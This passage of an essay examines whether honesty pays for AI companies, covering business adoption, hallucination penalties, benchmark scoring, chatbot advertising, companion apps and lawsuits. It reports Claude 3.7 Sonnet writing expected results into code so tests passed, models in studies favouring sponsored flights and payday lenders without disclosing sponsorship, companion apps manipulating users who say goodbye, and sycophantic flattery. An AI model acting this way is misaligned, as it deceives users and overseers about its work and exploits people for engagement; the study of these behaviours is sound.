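| Ramp, via Axios | April 2026 | Share of Ramp's customers paying for it | 32.3% | 34.4% |

The surveys disagree partly because they cover different customers. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups, including the coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its index counts paying customers rather than the amount they spend, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out. But both investors' surveys put Anthropic ahead in software development. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the coding market and OpenAI had 21%.

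### Are they paying for ability or honesty?

Business customers may be paying for a model that knows more, but such a model doesn't necessarily flatter less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rarely overpraised people on chemistry questions but often did on moral ones.

Buyers mostly cite ability and cost. The executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues chose Anthropic for software and data analysis because its models had improved quickly. Just over half said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI, and they mentioned greater trust through accuracy as one benefit. In an earlier Menlo survey, quoted by Willison (2024), companies that switched models most often cited security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). "Safety" might include truthful answers, but a company worried about leaks of customer data could have given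 the same reason.

Price may matter as much as quality once several models are good enough. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's economist notes that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching costs little. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ramp's data showed OpenAI recovering by August. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blames the slowdown partly on a run of Claude models that people disliked and on a strong competitor from OpenAI.

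Business customers therefore seem to notice within months when a model stops being the best value, much faster than the lunch seller could judge a business plan. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from usage charges, much of it without any long-term commitment, so these customers can leave easily. But existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to the research firm Sacra, which puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%.

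High spending doesn't prove that the customer is checking the work. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A company that doesn't notice spending on that scale may not be checking Claude's answers carefully either.

Outside coding, businesses seem to pay much less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of Claude's business version who don't write code spent less than $75 a month on average. The simpler explanation is that writing an email takes far less computation than rebuilding a large program, though these users could also find it harder to tell good answers from bad ones.

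Demand for accuracy can even slow a seller down. Tully and colleagues found that start-ups had 91% of the small market for AI software in finance and operations. They argue that established firms such as Intuit were slow to release AI products because their customers expected high accuracy. Tully and colleagues didn't compare error rates, so the start-ups' products may have been as accurate. If they were less accurate, the early sales went to the companies with less to lose from a mistake.

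Coding is also a rare case where customers could see a model being dishonest. In early 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made code pass its tests by writing in the expected results instead of solving the problem. The tests passed even though the program was broken. Programmers discovered this when they read the code or ran it on new inputs, and they complained. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 that May, it advertised that the new models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts.

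This is better evidence of a reward for honesty than the revenue figures, because the company treated honesty as a selling point in its own right. That took expert customers who could inspect the work and who soon ran into trouble because of the false success.

### Professional tools in law and medicine

Companies also sell AI to experts such as lawyers and doctors on the promise of reliable answers. Tully and colleagues estimate that American businesses spent about $650 million on legal AI and $1.5 billion on healthcare AI in 2025.

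LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. Magesh and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), tested this tool and its competitors on more than 200 legal questions, some of which rested on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions and Westlaw's on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

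The specialist tools were more accurate than the general one, as we would expect if lawyers pay for accuracy, but much less accurate than the advertising suggested. The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates are probably out of date, but the pattern of errors is more likely to last. LexisNexis's promise was about the links, and a lawyer can check in seconds that a link leads to a real case. To find out whether the case supports the argument, the lawyer has to read it.

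In medicine, one of the largest markets is for AI "scribes", which listen to an appointment and write the notes. Tully and colleagues put sales at $600 million in 2025. Doctors spend about an hour on paperwork for every five hours of care, and a good scribe can cut that by more than half. A doctor who reads the notes right after the appointment will remember it well enough to correct them, although careful reading uses up some of the time saved.

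*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system on recordings of people with and without a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. The Associated Press reported that year that Nabla, which used the system in its medical scribe, deleted the original recordings to protect patients' data, so a doctor who had forgotten a detail had no way to check it. Hospitals care about both privacy and accuracy, and Nabla gave up some accuracy for privacy.

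OpenEvidence shows that a product can carry advertising and still compete on accuracy. It answers medical questions free for doctors in the United States and earns money from drug companies and other advertisers that want to reach them. It promotes itself with citations to medical research, agreements with leading journals and, in 2025, a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam. Doctors can check the cited papers, and they have reason to care about errors because they answer to patients and colleagues and can be sued. If doctors stopped trusting the answers, the advertisers would lose their audience.

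Unlike an exam, though, a consultation has no answer key. Hurt and colleagues, physicians who tried OpenEvidence on five patient cases in 2025, rated its answers highly for relevance and clarity but found that it mostly reinforced the plans doctors had already made. Those plans may well have been right, and five cases are too few to show how often doctors would drop a bad plan after using the tool.

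### What have errors cost?

Google suffered the best-known penalty for a chatbot's mistake. In February 2023, an advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

That figure overstates how much the error alone cost Alphabet. Investors were probably reacting less to a wrong fact about a telescope than to a sign that Google might lose to its competitors in AI. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors were already worried that Google was falling behind. A few days later, a researcher showed that Microsoft's demonstration had also contained mistakes, including invented financial figures, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall by a comparable amount. Alphabet's share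 price recovered in about two months.

Courts have imposed smaller penalties, mostly on the people who used the chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with six cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and got the answer that it was.

Later penalties have been larger. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed official ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 after a brief that drew on AI tools included false citations. He wrote that some of the authorities had persuaded him, but when he looked them up, he found that they didn't exist. The same year, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references.

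In all three cases the professional paid, not the company that made the AI. So professionals have good reason to buy accurate tools, or to check the output of inaccurate ones, but the AI company loses money only if those customers switch to a competitor. Fines haven't stopped the problem. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions involving AI hallucinations, though the use of AI in legal work was also growing quickly.

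Sellers may bear more of the cost of errors as AI does more of the work. According to Franzen, Anthropic told investors that it isn't clear when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, or whether the limits on liability in Anthropic's contracts would be enforceable. The company also lists confident wrong answers among the risks to its business.

### Why do models guess?

Even if accuracy is valuable, companies still sell models that make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the industry's tests are partly to blame. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

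Some errors begin before post-training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also produce false ones. Its error rate when writing is roughly at least twice its error rate when judging whether a statement is valid. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

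A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Post-training could teach it to do so, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average, since even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including the programming test SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

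They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the target is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

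OpenAI's announcement of the paper gave results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply different penalties to those results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Score per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

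On a leaderboard that ignores mistakes, the model that was wrong three times as often as GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks above it. A small penalty would reverse the order, since anything above about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini first.

The commercial importance of this argument depends on how much customers rely on benchmarks. A high score brings publicity and may win over a buyer who has no other way to compare models. But 81% of the large companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues used or were testing models from at least three families, so many of them could compare the models on their own work. Human ratings can reward bluffing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research showing that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

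### Would customers accept "I don't know"?

Xing (2025), a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance in response to even 30% of questions. He also pointed out that working out how confident to be takes extra computation. He expected the economics to be different in areas such as medicine and finance, where a mistake can cost far more than the computation.

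Xing didn't test this on users, and the 30% is a rough guess. A chatbot can also look up a fact or give its best estimate, labeled as such, which is less annoying than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions as other ways to express uncertainty. But OpenAI decided in March 2026 to cut "needless caveats" from ChatGPT after user feedback, which suggests that consumers have limited patience for hedging.

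The right amount of caution depends on how much the customer loses from a mistake. If a right answer gains the customer *G* and a wrong one loses them *L*, they should want an answer only when the chance that it is right exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*). Suppose a bank earns $1,000 from each good loan and loses $9,000 on each bad one. It should want its chatbot to be at least 90% sure before recommending a loan. Someone who wants help with a pub quiz loses nothing by guessing, so their threshold is zero. A chatbot tuned to please the quiz player would be dangerous in the bank, while the quiz player would find the bank's chatbot tiresome because it would often decline to guess.

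Stating the confidence threshold openly, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, is a good idea because the same model could then serve both casual users and banks. A company with mostly casual users has less to gain from caution than one that sells to banks.

Some tests have changed since the paper came out, but a model that often guesses can still come first on a test that penalises wrong answers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Only three of the models in the first round scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points out of a possible 100. It led because it answered more questions correctly than its competitors, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 88% of the questions it didn't get right.

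### How soon do users find out?

The economists' models imply that a seller gains less from telling a customer something pleasing but false when the customer is likely to find out. The table applies this to common uses of AI, starting with those where customers would find out soonest. The timings are rough judgements.

| Task | When the user would find out | How likely they are to find out |
|---|---|---|
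| Code with thorough tests | Seconds or minutes | Very likely, if the tests cover the fault |
| Notes of a doctor's appointment | The same day | Likely if the doctor reads them, unlikely later |
| A legal citation | Days or weeks | Likely in a court case, because the other side has a reason to check |
| A sales forecast | Months | Likely, though bad luck can excuse a bad forecast |
| A tax calculation | A year or more | Fairly unlikely without an audit |
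| A hidden security flaw in working code | Months or years | Uncertain, and an attacker may find it first |
| A business plan | Months or years | The owner will notice a failure but may not learn the cause |
| Who was right in a quarrel | Perhaps never | Unlikely |

Code appears twice because a customer who can easily tell whether a program runs may not be able to tell whether it is secure. The strong sales of coding tools are therefore good evidence that accuracy is rewarded in the first row, weaker evidence for the sixth, and almost no evidence for the last two, which include much of the personal advice people seek from chatbots.

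A task can move up the table if somebody has a reason to check it. Opposing lawyers and judges find invented citations in court filings because they look them up, whereas the same citations in a private letter of advice might go unnoticed for years. The lunch seller would learn about the $2 loss much sooner by applying for a loan, because the bank would check the figures.

Tasks can also become harder to check. Anthropic wants Claude to take on assignments that last for weeks, and eventually to run millions of copies at once. According to Franzen, Anthropic warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of such systems. A programmer who once read every line might then see only a report that the work is finished and the tests have passed. If the same model wrote the code, the tests and the report, the programmer would be relying on the model to check its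 own work, much like the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real.

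## How do advertising, subscriptions and lawsuits change what pays?

Whether an agreeable answer makes money depends partly on how the company charges. A flat subscription brings in the same fee however much the customer talks, while each extra message adds to the company's computing bill. Advertising brings in more when people stay longer and return more often, and charging by use brings in more when they use the product more. Companion apps sell a relationship with an AI friend or romantic partner.

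### What is a longer conversation worth?

Suppose the lunch seller gets the honest answer about the $2 loss and leaves after 6 messages to rethink the price. If the answer is "This is a brilliant plan", the conversation lasts 30 messages and covers menus, logos and a second kitchen. Each message costs the company 1 cent in computing power. If the company carries advertising, it shows an ad after every third message and earns 6 cents per ad. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports that OpenAI initially charged about that much, $60 per thousand ads. If the company charges by use, the customer pays 3 cents a message. All the figures except the ad price are invented.

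| How the company charges | Profit from the honest conversation | Profit from the flattering conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription, fee already paid | −6 cents | −30 cents |
| Advertising | +6 cents | +30 cents |
| By use | +12 cents | +60 cents |

With a flat subscription, the flattering conversation costs the company 24 cents more, so it pays only if it makes the customer more likely to renew. At $20 a month, a rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of one more month's renewal would cover that cost, so flattery can still be profitable. But the company has no reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake, and it should prefer a short, correct answer if that wins just as many renewals.

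Charging by use looks worst in the table, but most customers who pay this way are businesses that watch their bills. In June 2026, Altman told CNBC that companies' concern over costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", Axios reported. A Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies found that 40% had cut their costs by less than 10% with AI. Charging by use also rewards unnecessary work more than agreement. Without flattering the user, a coding agent could run up a large bill by rewriting a program that was already fine.

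### Who carries advertising?

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began the test in the United States on February 9. ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. The more expensive personal plans and the business plans have no ads. By October 21, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

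OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. During the test, OpenAI did not show ads near discussion of health, mental health or politics, or to users it believed were under 18. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, which makes sense if a free message without an ad costs OpenAI money and earns it nothing.

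OpenAI's main promise about advertising is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) also says that ads will always be clearly labelled and separate from the answer, that there will always be a paid plan without ads, and that the company doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. That last promise doesn't cover how often people come back, and OpenAI had set a target for that three months earlier.

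Anthropic took the opposite position on February 4 in *Claude is a space to think*, promising no sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, no advertiser influence on its answers and no product placements that users haven't asked for. The company argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them. Anthropic doesn't rule out changing its position, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

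Anthropic could make this promise more easily than OpenAI could have, because it earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Its warning about expanding incentives is based on the history of other ad-supported products, and OpenAI's advertising is too new to show whether the warning is right. Fidji Simo, who wrote OpenAI's January announcement, had earlier led the launch of advertising in one such product, Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday.

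*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the published policies of companies including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Google shows ads above and below the AI Overviews in its search results and, in some markets, inside them, using the same auctions as for ordinary search. Microsoft puts ads in Copilot, separate from the answer. Meta states that it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. Meta can therefore profit from what people confide in a chatbot that shows no ads, and they may confide more in one that takes their side.

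Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. At the pre-holiday rate, ads earned about $1.70 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, while an American subscriber to Go pays $96 a year. The average includes people who never see an ad, but the gap is so wide that OpenAI probably still gains more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them a few extra ads in longer conversations. That could change, since ad revenue tripled between the end of August and Cyber Monday, though part of the rise was seasonal.

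### Do advertisements change the answers?

A company could change answers directly by telling its chatbot to favour sponsors, and many models would comply. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and encouraged them, but did not require them, to favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

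Many models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to those who didn't (49%).

The models rarely lied about the flights, but some praised the sponsored one more warmly, left out a price that would have made it look bad, or didn't mention the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, didn't disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. A rule against false statements would therefore have caught little of this behaviour.

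Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones, with broadly similar results. They also found a simple defence, which is for the user to ask first for a neutral comparison table, something the models could evidently produce all along. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

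The table wouldn't help someone who needs to hear that none of the options is good. In another test, a user described money troubles to models instructed to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. Both older OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials. In the original experiments, the newer GPT-5.1 recommended such loans 71% of the time.

These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to sell. OpenAI says it doesn't ask ChatGPT to do this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes ChatGPT's reply while a separate one searches for suitable ads, and a language model reads the conversation to nominate candidates. On this account, the ads don't affect the reply, which appears on time even if the ad system fails.

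Other evidence that advertising does not change answers is weaker. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people can trust an answer that misleads them, as the experiments on sycophancy found. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instructed models to work ads into their answers and found that scores on certain benchmarks fell by only about 2%, but a model could keep its score on such tests and still recommend the wrong flight.

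An outsider could check OpenAI's promise by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions from free accounts and from accounts without ads, then comparing which brands it recommends. If it consistently recommended advertisers' brands more often to the free accounts, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

That comparison couldn't detect the indirect effect that worries Anthropic. If a company trains its chatbot to bring people back more often in the hope of earning more ad revenue, free and paying users will talk to the same more agreeable model. No public experiment has measured this effect. Measuring it would require knowing why a company chose one version of a model over another, which outsiders usually learn only from leaks and lawsuits.

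OpenAI's promise also covers only the ads it sells. AI agents increasingly rely on tools built by other companies, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tools that insert advertising into the material an agent reads. An agent booking a delivery van for the lunch seller could pass on such an ad as its own advice, and OpenAI would earn nothing from it.

### Companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai make money from subscriptions, extra features and, in some cases, advertising, so they gain when users stay attached. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

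| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss out on, or described the companion grabbing the user by the arm.

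Flourish, a wellness app, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. Its score of zero fits the theory that revenue drives the tactic, but it is only one app, and a company that cares about wellbeing may differ in both how it charges and how it trains its chatbot. Advertising doesn't explain the ranking well either, since Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

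The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion said, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", people stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, a plea not to leave because the companion needed the user, more than doubled the time people stayed.

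Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained many of the extra messages that followed the pushier tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. An app that counted messages would record all of this as greater engagement.

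The tactics can also hurt the company. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. As with flattery, the company stands to gain most from the tactics people find least objectionable. Nobody in these experiments was a long-standing customer, though, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may respond differently to "Please don't leave".

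In these farewells, the companion resists what the user wants, so they aren't sycophancy. But they show that a chatbot can keep users engaged without satisfying them. A company that trains on engagement could end up with a chatbot that agrees with users and then tries to stop them from leaving.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o validated his most self-destructive thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They argue that sycophancy is a product defect, and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it and rushed its safety testing.

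OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its response that November, OpenAI said the chatbot had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The company had introduced parental controls in September.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and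 wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Courts have decided little of what the complaints allege. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to go ahead. The judge let Garcia treat the app as a product that could be defective, and declined at that stage to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided their claims.

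### Does liability reach everyday flattery?

Even very rare cases of severe harm can cost enough to change which chatbot is more profitable. In the earlier subscription example, each subscriber was worth $26 more to a company whose chatbot subtly flattered users than to its honest competitor. Suppose three subscribers in every million came to serious harm and each case cost the company $10 million. The legal cost would average $30 per subscriber, making the flattering chatbot less profitable than the honest one.

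Suppose the lunch seller loses $2 on each of 3,000 lunches and blames the chatbot. A lawyer would probably charge more than the $6,000 lost to pursue the case. The seller would have to show that the chatbot caused the loss, even though the seller chose the price, and deal with terms of use that warn against relying on the answers. Millions of people could lose money this way without any of them suing.

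Courts can provide a remedy for small losses when the facts are simpler. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had made up. But that case involved a false statement about the airline's own fares, and a chatbot can call a business plan brilliant without promising anything.

A company that worries only about lawsuits may therefore try to detect users in crisis and treat them carefully while still flattering everyone else. Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can learn to treat a small group of users differently, though in their experiments that group was treated worse. The strategy depends on recognising danger in time, which is hard when someone's state of mind deteriorates over hundreds of messages. If companies can't recognise it reliably, the safest course is to make the model less sycophantic with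 everyone. The lunch seller would then benefit too, even though the lawsuits are about much more serious matters.

New laws focus on severe harm too. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

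That is a lot compared with a monthly subscription, but SB 243 does not forbid undeserved praise or agreement with a false belief. An early draft would have come closer to addressing the commercial incentive by restricting unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

Attorneys general have asked for more. In December 2025, more than 40 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Replika, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, safety tests before release, and freedom for outside evaluators to publish their findings without the company's approval. They warned that companies might already be breaking state laws. They treated sycophancy as a problem in its own right, but most of their examples involve severe harm, including deaths, violence and sexual conversations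 with children.

Consumer protection law could also apply to ordinary flattery, because it punishes businesses that mislead customers about what they are selling. A company that advertised its chatbot as candid, while its own tests showed that it agreed with most bad plans, could face legal action even if no single user had lost much. Similarly, if OpenAI secretly let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers, its repeated assurances that they don't would make a case against it much easier. This gives companies a reason to keep their specific promises, though it also encourages them to word promises vaguely.

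### Can buyers see honesty well enough to pay for it?

Customers can see whether a chatbot carries advertising, and Anthropic has made its lack of ads a selling point. Its Super Bowl ads in February 2026 mocked OpenAI's advertising plans. In Klein and Leffler's terms, that campaign works as a kind of deposit, because Anthropic would lose much of the campaign's value if it introduced ads later. But customers can learn only about one of the seller's motives from the absence of ads, not about how its chatbot behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried no ads but still often overpraised people on moral questions.

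Buyers ought to learn more from published tests. A careful buyer can find out how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, because Artificial Analysis tests many companies' models in the same way. Sycophancy is harder to look up, since OpenAI doesn't publish a score for every model and the outside benchmarks disagree. Anthropic has released Petri, a free tool that holds simulated conversations with any company's model and scores the model's behaviour, including sycophancy. Researchers can use Petri to compare competing models, but someone choosing between two phone apps is unlikely to.

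Certification could help customers use such results, as crash-test ratings do for car buyers. Evans and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and the audits that the attorneys general requested could provide the evidence. No seal for honest chatbots is yet familiar to consumers. A certifier would also have to decide whether the evasive answer about the lunches passes.

Personality settings let customers choose how a chatbot talks to them, and a ChatGPT user who picks "Candid" is asking for something other than comfort. But "Candid" describes a manner, and a blunt chatbot can still agree with a bad plan. The setting would mean more if OpenAI published how often each personality corrects users who are wrong. OpenAI could also publish which personality people keep after a few months and whether they renew more often, which would be better evidence of demand than any experiment so far.

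For now, customers can learn most by testing a chatbot themselves. A business can run several models on last year's loan applications and see which ones spot the failures. An individual can ask for a table of costs and prices before asking for an opinion. A lunch seller, for example, would see a cost of $11 next to a price of $9.
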